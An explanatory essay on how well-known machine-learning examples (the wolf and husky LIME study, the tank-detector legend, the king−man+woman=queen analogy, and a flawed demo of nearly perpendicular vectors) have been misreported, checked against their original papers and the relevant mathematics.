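Like the apartment-price study, the wolf and husky experiment measured how people respond to an explanation of a model, but many people retell it as a discovery about a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to test LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), their method for explaining individual predictions of any classifier.

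### How LIME works

To explain why a classifier gave a photograph a certain label, LIME first divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. It then makes thousands of copies, turns a random selection of patches grey in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. Finally it fits a linear model *g* that predicts the classifier's output from the patches that are still visible. The best *g* is the one that minimises

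Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies *z*, f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, and the weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. A cap on the number of patches in *g* keeps the explanation short.

In an invented example, a picture has only two patches, one showing snow and the other an animal. The classifier's score for "wolf" is 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with only the snow, 0.10 with only the animal and 0.05 with neither. The formula 0.05 + 0.80 × snow + 0.05 × animal gives all four scores exactly, where each word is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. The snow counts for sixteen times as much as the animal. The formula applies only to this picture and its altered copies, which is why the method's name includes "local".

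Ribeiro and colleagues checked that LIME's explanations match what a classifier does by trying it on simple text classifiers whose important words they already knew. LIME found more than 90 percent of those words on average. They used the wolves and huskies to find out whether such explanations help people.

### The experiment and a partial repeat

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran their 20 training photographs through Inception, Google's pre-trained image-recognition network, and took the activations from an early layer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, on those activations. It labelled 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. They wrote that they had trained this bad classifier "intentionally".

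An early version of the paper describes the 27 participants as graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications, while the final version mentions only graduate students. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, and the other two mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Participants said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each participant had mentioned snow or the background.

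The measured result is that 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow before seeing the explanations, and 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow afterwards. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not for most of it. The fault was also unusually easy to describe, since a single cue separated all the training photographs, so the experiment is weaker evidence that LIME would help people find a subtle fault.

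*Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Utrecht University, repeats the part of the experiment that needs no participants. Van Busschbach did not have the original photographs and instead collected 15 of wolves with snow in the lower half and 15 of huskies without it, using 20 for training and 10 for testing. The classifier worked directly from pixel colours instead of Inception's activations. It got seven of the ten test photographs right, which is weak evidence that it had learned anything, because random guessing would do at least that well about 17 percent of the time.

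The classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, and LIME highlighted mainly the snow, as in the original. For a wolf, LIME also highlighted a brown leg, apparently because most of the training wolves had a leg in roughly the same place. For a husky without snow, it highlighted nothing. Turning patches grey never adds snow, so the classifier answered "husky" for every copy of the picture and the linear model had no differences to fit.

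The highlighted patches also changed somewhat when van Busschbach used a different random selection, or black instead of grey. Ribeiro and colleagues had called their method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had also found sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Van Busschbach concludes that LIME can expose a crude bias but is too inconsistent for high-stakes uses. The thesis supports the claim that LIME can reveal reliance on snow, but van Busschbach did not test whether the explanations change people's trust.

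### How the experiment changed in retelling

Two of the retellings are a set of Singh's slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, and a 2017 news item about a talk he gave, by UCI Applied Innovation, part of the University of California, Irvine. The other four are *Explaining Models* (Toch, 2019), a university lecture; *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021), a review; PNNL's *Decoding the "Black Box" of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), a feature from a US national laboratory; and Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a web page from an AI company. PNNL's feature cites no source, but it probably describes this experiment, since the animals and the plot match.

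| Account | Misleading background | How well the classifier did | Was the fault deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Snow behind the wolves | 8 of the 10 photographs shown to participants | Yes |
| Singh | Snow behind the wolves | "Only 1 mistake!" | No mention |
| UCI Applied Innovation | Snow behind the wolves | Seemed to work at first | No mention |
| Toch | No mention | 90 percent accuracy | No mention |
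| Ayyar and colleagues | Snow, without saying behind which animal | No mention | No mention |
| PNNL | Huskies indoors, wolves outdoors | Failed on new photographs | No mention |
| Aveni | Snow behind the huskies | High accuracy at first | No mention |

The word "intentionally" disappeared early, even from slides by Singh, one of the people who had written it. His slides lead from "Only 1 mistake!" to "We've built a great snow detector…". He may well have explained the set-up aloud, and later slides in the deck give the 27 participants' answers, but someone who finds the slides online will see what looks like a surprise discovery. In the news item, one of Singh's students made the classifier in a few hours and it "seemed to work—at first". Readers will probably conclude that the classifier fooled the student, but it was meant to fool only the participants.

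Guestrin (2022), in the Stanford lecture *CS229*, stays closer to the paper by introducing the example as a user study. But his slides say the researchers trained a neural network, when they trained only the logistic regression. The paper is also imprecise about this, at one point describing the snow as something "the neural network was using".

The omission matters most in the review, where Ayyar and colleagues cite the classifier's reliance on snow as a limitation of a trained network and write that such limitations raise ethical and reliability concerns that developers need to address before wider use. Those concerns may be justified, but a planted fault is not evidence for them.

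Toch's slide gives a figure of 90 percent and cites the paper directly below it, but the paper reports no such accuracy for the wolf classifier. It reports 94 percent for a different classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts. The source of Toch's number is unclear. The number makes the story more dramatic, because people would seem to have no reason to look further into a model that is right nine times out of ten.

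Aveni's page gives the wrong year, puts the wrong animal in the snow, and describes researchers who "found something odd" when they looked more closely. Swapping the animals doesn't change the lesson, so a reader has no reason to notice. The same swap appears in FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Explainable AI* (2025), a teaching text for schools, in which pupils look at photographs of huskies in snow and wolves in woods and work out what a model might learn from them. This is a good illustration, and the swap does no harm because the text doesn't present it as an experiment that somebody ran.

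PNNL's version differs most from the paper. In it, the program "failed miserably" on new photographs, and the researchers then used explainable AI to find the cause. In the paper, the researchers knew the cause from the start, and the classifier got most of the new photographs right as long as the wolves stood in snow. The failure on new photographs does appear in an older story about tanks.

### The tank detector

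In a common version of the tank story, the US Army wants a neural network that can find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers train one on half of their photographs, and it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

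*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, collects more than twenty versions of the story. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under clouds. In a 2012 beginner's guide by Blay Whitby, the clue is the angle of the shadows, which differed because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer went back after lunch. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons. A 2002 lecture at Rice University moved it to the 1991 Gulf War and put the network in unmanned tanks, which did nothing on sunny days and fired wildly on hazy ones.

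Nobody has found a report of the experiment. Writers who give a source usually cite a recent book, often one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, but these books don't lead to an original report. Jeff Kaufman looked for the origin in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) and noticed a difference between two texts from 1992. A paper by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduces the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the neural-network approach to AI). Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do* has almost the same passage without the words "the legend of". Neither text cites a source, and readers of the book aren't told that the story may be a legend.

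A second hedge seems to have disappeared between a web page and a textbook, both of which Gwern quotes. In 1998 Neil Fraser told the story with 100 photographs of tanks and 100 without, half of each locked in a vault, and said it might be apocryphal. A computer-architecture textbook by Linda Null and Julia Lobur, first published in 2003, has the same numbers and sequence of events, including 50 "secret" photographs from each group, but presents them as a project that the US military carried out. Fraser concluded that a network with more than a few dozen neurons is almost impossible to analyse. In the textbook, understanding becomes impossible above "10 to 20 neurons". Neither number comes from a measurement, and researchers have since worked out how larger networks do some tasks, including the small transformer that adds with waves.

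The tank story may have begun as a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had retold the story, and said that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, Fredkin had heard a speaker in Los Angeles describe a network that could detect tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, though he did not claim that anyone had checked this.

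Gwern thinks the speaker was probably describing work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who built a tank detector for aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal later recalled that the detector worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no publication answered Fredkin's objection. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so this detector probably could not have made the mistake in the story. As people repeated Fredkin's remark, they turned his guess into a finding, and they would have had to invent an ending in which the Army discovers the mistake.

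This is a good reconstruction, but parts of it are uncertain. Fredkin was recalling a meeting from half a century before and did not name the speaker. He also remembered one picture with tanks and one without, whereas Kanal and Randall used many images. But the case against the popular story does not depend on who the speaker was. Its versions differ in the decade, the country, the camera and the clue, and Kaufman points out that none of the many people who would have worked on such a project has come forward to correct the story.

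### Whether the truth of the story matters

Fraser wrote that the tank story might be apocryphal, "but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem perfectly. He is right about the basic lesson. A reader can see that a network could learn the weather instead of the tanks just by imagining the photographs, which is all Fredkin asked his audience to do. But an invented case cannot show that large networks are impossible to analyse, or that such mistakes are common.

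The lesson holds in at least one case that Gwern quotes. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich wanted a classifier for 54 classes of insects, and his student workers photographed the specimens one class at a time. The specimens lay in alcohol, and the bubbles in it varied from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influence the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

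Dietterich's case both supports and weakens Fraser's argument, since Dietterich apparently knew the tank story and made the mistake anyway. His own advice, which is more practical than the legend's moral, is to always randomise the order of the work, even without knowing what the randomisation is meant to control for.

Gwern argues that people should stop telling the tank story and use real examples. The legend doesn't show how common or serious such faults are, and people who build tools like LIME need real cases to test them on. The story may also make people complacent by suggesting that AI systems fail in obvious and amusing ways. With a real example, people can ask which clue the classifier used, how much accuracy it lost without that clue, and how anyone found out.

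Gwern reports in the essay that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that an older type of image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. A neural network used the right parts of the horses in the same collection, although it may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes. The horse example therefore doesn't support the popular moral that neural networks in particular are prone to shortcuts.

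*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines models that first learn to represent images without labels. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners. Some of the models identified fish partly by whether a person was in the picture, because people often pose with certain kinds of fish. The researchers selected the fish photographs that contained people and reweighted them to break the link between people and particular fish. Accuracy then dropped below 80 percent for SimCLR and was only 75.6 percent for Barlow Twins.

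Even a documented shortcut may not be a fault. Gwern describes a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them, so a ruler is a sign of concern and might remain useful in a clinic. The shortcut becomes a problem if rulers appear in photographs for some other reason. Only a test in the setting where doctors would use the classifier can show whether the shortcut is reliable there.

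Gwern also thinks the danger from biased datasets is exaggerated. Developers now often vary the brightness of training images on purpose, and large collections contain pictures from so many cameras and places that one accidental clue rarely works for all of them. In a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, a classifier trained to recognise cars in one collection fell from 57 percent accuracy on that collection to 36 percent on another, a large loss but not a total failure. Gwern worries more about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, a problem that better data would not fix.

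More recent research suggests that shortcuts remain a substantial problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identifies 124 misleading associations in real-world datasets and uses them to study large models that process both images and text. In one example, a model mistakes walking with ski poles for skiing, and in another it takes a person near a lake to be wet. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) finds that shortcuts can survive further training of the whole model and carry over to other leading models. They reduced accuracy on a tested class of images by up to 95 percent. We can't infer the typical drop from this worst case, but it makes it hard to believe that the problem is mostly solved in today's models.

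People who cite the wolf story could also use an example from the same paper in which nobody planted the fault. A classifier with 94 percent accuracy sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject, and its accuracy was only 57.3 percent. After they removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6 percent on the newsgroup posts but rose to 69.0 percent on the web pages. They note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not work on other text.

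## King minus man plus woman equals queen

The equation king − man + woman = queen comes from a real experiment, unlike the tank story. But the standard version of the test excludes "king" from the possible answers. When other researchers put it back, the program usually answers "king".

### Word vectors and the analogy test

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents one word. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced a training method called skip-gram, which they later released in the software word2vec. Skip-gram goes through a large collection of text and adjusts each word's numbers so that they help predict the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

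The analogy test uses these vectors to answer questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The program computes king − man + woman and returns the word *x* with the highest value of

cos(x, king − man + woman), where x is not "king", "man" or "woman"

Cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

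The vectors in this example are invented. The first number stands for royalty and the second for femaleness, although the entries of real word vectors have no such labels. King minus man plus woman is (6, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (6, 2).

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine similarity to (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (6, 1) | 0.99 |
| queen | (5, 4) | 0.94 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.89 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 0.71 |
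| aunt | (1, 3) | 0.60 |

The closest word to the result is "king" because the step from man to woman, (0, 1), is too small to move the result far from "king", while the step from king to queen is (−1, 3). Once the three input words are excluded, "queen" is much closer to the result than "aunt".

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that if every vector has length 1, the program is really looking for the word that maximises

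cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

"King" is hard to outscore because its first term is 1, the highest possible value, and its other two terms nearly cancel if "king" is about as similar to "man" as to "woman". "Queen" has a lower first term, so it can score higher than "king" only if it is much more similar to "woman" than to "man".

### What the 2013 papers measured

Mikolov and colleagues took the king and queen example from an earlier paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, which used vectors from a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time. They then wrote a test of 19,544 questions about 14 relations. Of these, 8,869 were semantic questions about capitals, currencies, cities and states, and male and female family words. The other 10,675 were syntactic questions about features such as plurals and tenses. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the expected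 word, so synonyms counted as mistakes.

The best skip-gram vectors answered 65.6 percent of the questions correctly, which is impressive because the program had to pick one word from a vocabulary of up to a million. When skip-gram and the recurrent network learned from the same text, skip-gram answered 55 percent of the semantic questions correctly and the recurrent network only 9 percent. The king and queen example is a semantic question, and it came from recurrent network vectors, a kind that got more than nine in ten such questions wrong.

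Mikolov and colleagues were open about the errors. They printed a table of sample answers that gives "plutonium" as the chemical symbol for uranium, and noted that the table would score only about 60 percent. They reported average accuracy for semantic and syntactic questions, and Levy and Goldberg later broke the results down by relation. The figures below are for Levy and Goldberg's own skip-gram vectors and an improved formula that multiplies similarities instead of adding them. The improved formula answered 67 percent of questions correctly overall, compared with 63 percent for the original.

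| Relation | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | Athens, Greece | 91 |
| Nationality | Switzerland, Swiss | 89 |
| Comparative | great, greater | 86 |
| Family words by gender | brother, sister | 76 |
| Plural nouns | mouse, mice | 72 |
| City and state | Chicago, Illinois | 57 |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent, apparently | 24 |
| Currency | Angola, kwanza | 15 |

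Someone who knew only the king and queen example would not expect the same method to fail on most currencies.

The paper notes in brackets in its results section that "we discard the input question words during this search", but its introduction has already said that king minus man plus woman gives a vector closest to "Queen". Similarly, the introduction to *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) says that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to "Paris" "than to any other word vector", and only the results section explains that the search leaves out the input words.

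### Putting the input words back

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test without the exclusion. The program returned the starting word, the equivalent of "king", in 93 percent of cases and the equivalent of "woman" in 5 percent, so at most 2 percent of its answers could have been right.

Linzen also tested how much the usual score depends on the offset, the difference between the vectors of a pair such as man and woman. For plurals, a program that ignored the offset and returned the starting word's nearest neighbour was right 70 percent of the time. Moving in the opposite direction still gave the right answer 45 percent of the time, because a noun's plural is often the closest word to it. Across all relations, the standard method scored 60 percent and the nearest-neighbour method about 24 percent, so the offset helps, but a good score on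 plurals is weak evidence of a consistent plural direction. Reversing the questions reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, although the reversed questions use the same two offsets. For cities and states, accuracy fell from 69 to 17 percent, which makes sense because a state has many cities.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder test with 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Without the exclusion, the starting word was again the most likely answer. With it, accuracy still fell as the distance between the starting word and the correct answer grew. The method did best on inflections such as *follow* and *followed*, with 59 percent, and got only 8 percent for derived words such as *home* and *homeless*. (The paper prints these figures as 0.59% and 0.08%, but they must be proportions.)

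They also tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using ten other pairs, such as *tell* and *retell*. Only *apply* and *reapply* gave the right answer. The other nine gave "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". If adding "re-" corresponded to one fixed direction, the choice of pair would not matter.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the 2013 test with vectors that Google had trained on news articles. Allowing the input words as answers reduced accuracy from 74 to 21 percent. This drop is smaller than the one Linzen found, so the size of the effect depends on the vectors, but most of the new errors were of the same kind, such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

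### How the exclusion affected claims about bias

Researchers have used the same test to show that word vectors contain stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) takes its title from one answer, and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" is another well-known example. But a program that is barred from repeating an input word can't return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the restriction, the standard method returned "doctor" and "computer programmer".

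Getting the starting word back doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias, because that word tends to be the closest match whether they are biased or not. The analogy test is a poor measure of bias with or without excluding the input words as answers. Nissim and colleagues stress that other methods do find human biases in word vectors. The 2016 paper also had its own analogy formula, which still matched "doctor" with "nurse" for the pair *he* and *she* after Nissim and colleagues removed its restrictions.

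The 2016 paper also searched only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", number 51,839. Nissim and colleagues could get "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "doctors" as the female counterpart of "doctor" by changing this limit and one other setting.

Nissim and colleagues found a worse problem in a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues, which reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the question backwards, and the vectors had paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". They corrected this in later versions. But the last version gave "warzone" as an answer to a question about Muslims, and that word ranked about 7,000th on average when Nissim and colleagues reran the search. Anyone who can choose both the question and how far down the list of answers to look can find a stereotype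 in almost any set of vectors.

### How later texts present the equation

Many later accounts give the equation without mentioning that the search excludes the three input words. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) states that "queen" is the word whose vector comes closest. Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*, an article for general readers, writes that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" "roughly equals" "queen". "Roughly" marks the match as approximate, but it doesn't make up for the omission, because the result is usually closer to "king" than to "queen".

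*Confusion2Vec* (2018) says that king − man + *queen* should give "woman". With the invented vectors above, that sum is (10, 4), which has a higher royalty value than either "king" or "queen". The sum for "woman" should be man − king + queen. This is probably a slip, but it suggests that people can repeat the equation without working through it.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the test as a search for the highest cosine similarity and do not mention the exclusion there. They also rearrange the equation as king − queen ≈ man − woman, which means that the two offsets are nearly equal. This is a stronger claim than the test supports, since the test shows only that "queen" scores higher than the other permitted words. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) examined the offsets directly and found that they are generally not similar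 enough for the arithmetic to work without the exclusion.

### The evidence for linear structure

Excluding the three words in the question is reasonable if the aim is to answer analogy questions, since a person would also rule them out, as Linzen points out. The standard method also beat the versions that ignored all or part of the offset in every category he tested, which suggests that offsets contain some information about relations. Mikolov and colleagues found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, as one would expect if related pairs share a direction but each pair's offset also deviates from it.

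Rogers and colleagues got much better results with a method that learns from many examples what female words have in common and looks for a female word close to "king". It worked about as well when the input words were allowed as answers. The vectors therefore contain information about gender that subtracting one pair of words does not reliably extract.

Researchers now also have a better explanation of where the pattern comes from. According to *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021), earlier theories relied on strong assumptions, for example that word vectors spread evenly through space. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the linear structure from how often words occur together. Its theory also explains why the pattern, surprisingly, survives when researchers delete all the word pairs for a relation, such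 as king with queen and man with woman, from the training text. The relation in the vectors must then come from the words' wider contexts.

The example is now often used to introduce the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in their activations. Lee and colleagues think early findings like this one probably helped make the idea prominent. They count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also distinguish a strong version, that *all* the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that *some* are. Even a perfect king and queen result would support only the weak version, for one relation and one set of vectors. Word2vec also gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, while a language model's activations for a word change with the sentence.

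Newer work tests language models directly, with mixed results. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for gender, plurals and countries' capitals in Llama 2, but that work found none for the relation between a part and its whole. Other models represent days of the week and months as circles, and numbers as spirals. One study of two models found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. These findings count against the strong version and support the weak one, although researchers still dispute the geometry of some concepts.

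The original arithmetic also works less well inside a language model. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) found it only somewhat effective on the raw activations of Llama-2-7b, and more effective in a part of the activations that represents meaning. A model's activations for "boat" also represent its spelling and its rhyme with "coat", which don't help with an analogy about water.

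*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a theory of why language models develop linear structure and supports it with tests on sentence pairs that differ only in language. Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the final layer, just before the model produces its next word, so it cannot justify claims about the middle layers.

The result can also depend on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to the network's activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent.

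## Ten thousand nearly perpendicular vectors in a hundred dimensions

If a network represents features as directions, the number of features it can keep apart depends on how many directions fit into its activation space. An *n*-dimensional space has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions. In *superposition*, a network represents more than *n* features by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some interference between the features. Researchers have to study real models to find out whether they use superposition, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions available is a matter of geometry.

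Grant Sanderson, who explains mathematics with animations on the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, tried to show the answer in an August 2024 video about how language models might store facts. He ran a short program that made 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and then nudged them, step by step, closer to perpendicular. A plot of the angles between all the pairs seemed to show that every angle was between 89 and 91 degrees.

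*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of the lesson, still follows this result with "Amazing!", but a correction comes immediately after. The code had a mistake, and "a few pairs" of vectors, "hiding in the wings of the plot", had moved to dot products near ±1, so they pointed in almost the same or almost opposite directions. Sanderson and Sun add that the result is probably impossible for 100,000 vectors, apparently a slip for 10,000. A short calculation shows that it is impossible for either number.

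### Why the vectors cannot fit

For two vectors of length 1, the dot product is simply the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.0175 at 89 degrees. The *Welch bound* states that among any N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, where N is larger than d, at least one pair has a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

The proof adds up the squared dot products of all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself. If v is a vector written as a column, vvᵀ is a d × d matrix whose diagonal entries add up to 1. The sum of these matrices over all N vectors has d eigenvalues that add up to N, and the squares of the eigenvalues add up to the total of the squared dot products. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the total is at least d × (N/d)², or N²/d. The pairs of a vector with itself account for N of this, so the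 other N(N − 1) pairs contribute at least N²/d − N. At least one of those pairs has a squared dot product as large as their average, which is at least the expression under the square root.

For the demonstration, the total must be at least 10,000² / 100, or one million. The vectors paired with themselves contribute 10,000. If every other pair were between 89 and 91 degrees apart, each would add at most 0.000305, and all 99,990,000 together would add at most about 30,500. The total would then be about 960,000 short. The bound therefore implies that some pair has a cosine of at least 0.0995 in absolute value, so its vectors are either at most 84.3 degrees apart or at least 95.7.

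By this bound, fitting 10,000 vectors at angles of 89 to 91 degrees to one another takes at least 2,472 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, at most 103 vectors fit, three more than the number of perpendicular axes. Sanderson and Sun introduce near-perpendicularity with a looser range of 85 to 95 degrees, but even that range allows at most 412 vectors in 100 dimensions.

Real arrangements may not get as far as the bound allows. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, ran a similar experiment in which the program worked properly, using up to 32,000 vectors and between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. He fitted a formula to the largest overlap that remained in each run:

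largest overlap ≈ √(1.293 × ln(N/d) / d)

For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, slightly outside the tested sizes, the formula gives a closest pair about 76 degrees apart. By the same formula, getting every pair within one degree of perpendicular takes roughly 4,000 dimensions, 40 times as many as Sanderson used. The formula is fitted to one method's results, so a better method might need fewer dimensions, but no method can do it in fewer than 2,472.

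### How the plot misled

Suppose someone makes 100 copies of each of the space's 100 perpendicular axes. Each of the resulting 10,000 vectors is exactly perpendicular to 9,900 of the others and parallel to the remaining 99, so about 99 percent of the pairs are at 90 degrees and 1 percent are at 0. A plot of the angles has a huge spike at 90 degrees, which looks like an impressive result even though the set contains only 100 different directions.

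This arrangement also has a total of exactly one million, the lowest possible. The Welch calculation gives the minimum total but not how it is distributed among the pairs. All the pairs can overlap a little, or 1 percent can overlap completely and the rest not at all.

The correction's "a few pairs" is an understatement. Each ordered pair contributes at most 1 to the total, so making up the missing 960,000 takes at least about 480,000 pairs, counting each pair once. That is only about 1% of the 50 million pairs in the plot, but it means that each vector has, on average, at least about 96 others outside the range.

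A page of online study notes, *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, has a copy of what appears to be Sanderson's program, which suggests why the vectors bunched together. The program adjusts the vectors to reduce a loss, which adds up the amount by which each pair's overlap exceeds 0.01. One pair with an overlap of 1 therefore adds about as much as eleven pairs with an overlap of 0.1. The loss is about 7 million for the random starting vectors, nearly 9 million if every pair has an overlap of 0.0995, and only about 980,000 for the 100 copies of 100 axes. Stacking vectors on top of each other can therefore lower the loss a lot, even if the stacking is imperfect.

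Guha avoided this by raising each overlap to a power between 40 and 60 before adding them up. The largest overlaps then dominate the sum, so stacked vectors become the worst arrangement instead of nearly the best.

The copied program plots angles from 0 to 180 degrees, so the stacked pairs should be inside the frame. But it divides that range into 1,000 bars, and about eleven in the middle hold nearly all the pairs, so the low bars at the ends would be easy to miss. Printing the smallest and largest angles would have exposed the fault.

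### What the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

Sanderson presented the demonstration as an example of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984 about moving points into a space with fewer dimensions. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, states it as follows. Take any *k* points and an error ε between 0 and 1. If

n > 8 ln(k) / ε²

then there is a linear map into *n* dimensions that changes the squared distance between any two of the points by a factor of no less than 1 − ε and no more than 1 + ε.

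The original number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. In Luisto's example, about 7,000 dimensions are enough to represent 10,000 images of a million pixels each within an error of 0.1, and about 13,000 are enough for ten million images. Luisto traces the constant 8 to a set of lecture notes and lists other sources that give 16, 20 or 200. Larsen and Nelson prove in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that for some sets of points no map can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

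The lemma yields nearly perpendicular vectors by mapping many perpendicular axes from a very large space into a smaller one. Solving the formula for the number of axes shows that it can grow exponentially with *n*, the dimension of the smaller space. But the exponent contains the factor ε²/8, which is tiny when ε is small, and the error in the angles is about twice the error in the distances. With an allowed overlap of one third, Luisto finds that the lemma guarantees about 13 vectors in 768 dimensions, far fewer than the space's 768 perpendicular axes. With an allowed overlap of 0.1, the space needs roughly 30,000 dimensions before the lemma guarantees more vectors than there are axes. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, ε is 0.86, which is too large to rule out any angle.

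These guarantees are floors, and it is easy to mistake them for ceilings. Guha calculates that the lemma "bounds" the language model Llama 2 7B to about 8 directions at a certain overlap, and contrasts this with the model's 32,000 token vectors. There is no conflict between the two numbers, because the lemma says only that at least 8 directions fit. (It also matters that Guha's overlap is a typical upper value for the model's tokens and many pairs exceed it.)

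The exact maximum is unknown in most cases, since finding it is closely related to unsolved problems about packing spheres. Luisto also derives an upper bound from the area of a high-dimensional sphere, but it is far too high to be useful. It allows about 10¹³⁴ vectors in 768 dimensions at an overlap of 0.1, and the same method would allow 10¹¹⁶ exactly perpendicular vectors, when the true limit is 768. Luisto puts the number achievable in practice at an overlap of 0.1 between about a thousand and a hundred thousand.

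### A more direct argument for exponential growth

The Longest path search blog post *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* questions whether the lemma is the right source for the claim about nearly perpendicular vectors. It says that the two are related, but that one doesn't obviously translate into the other. Luisto's derivation connects them, though the numbers it gives are weak.

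If vectors may be slightly less than 90 degrees apart, the number that fit into *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*. The post starts with a reason to doubt this. If no two vectors may be less than 90 degrees apart, at most 2*n* fit, namely the axes and their opposites, and it would be odd if allowing slightly smaller angles raised the number so much.

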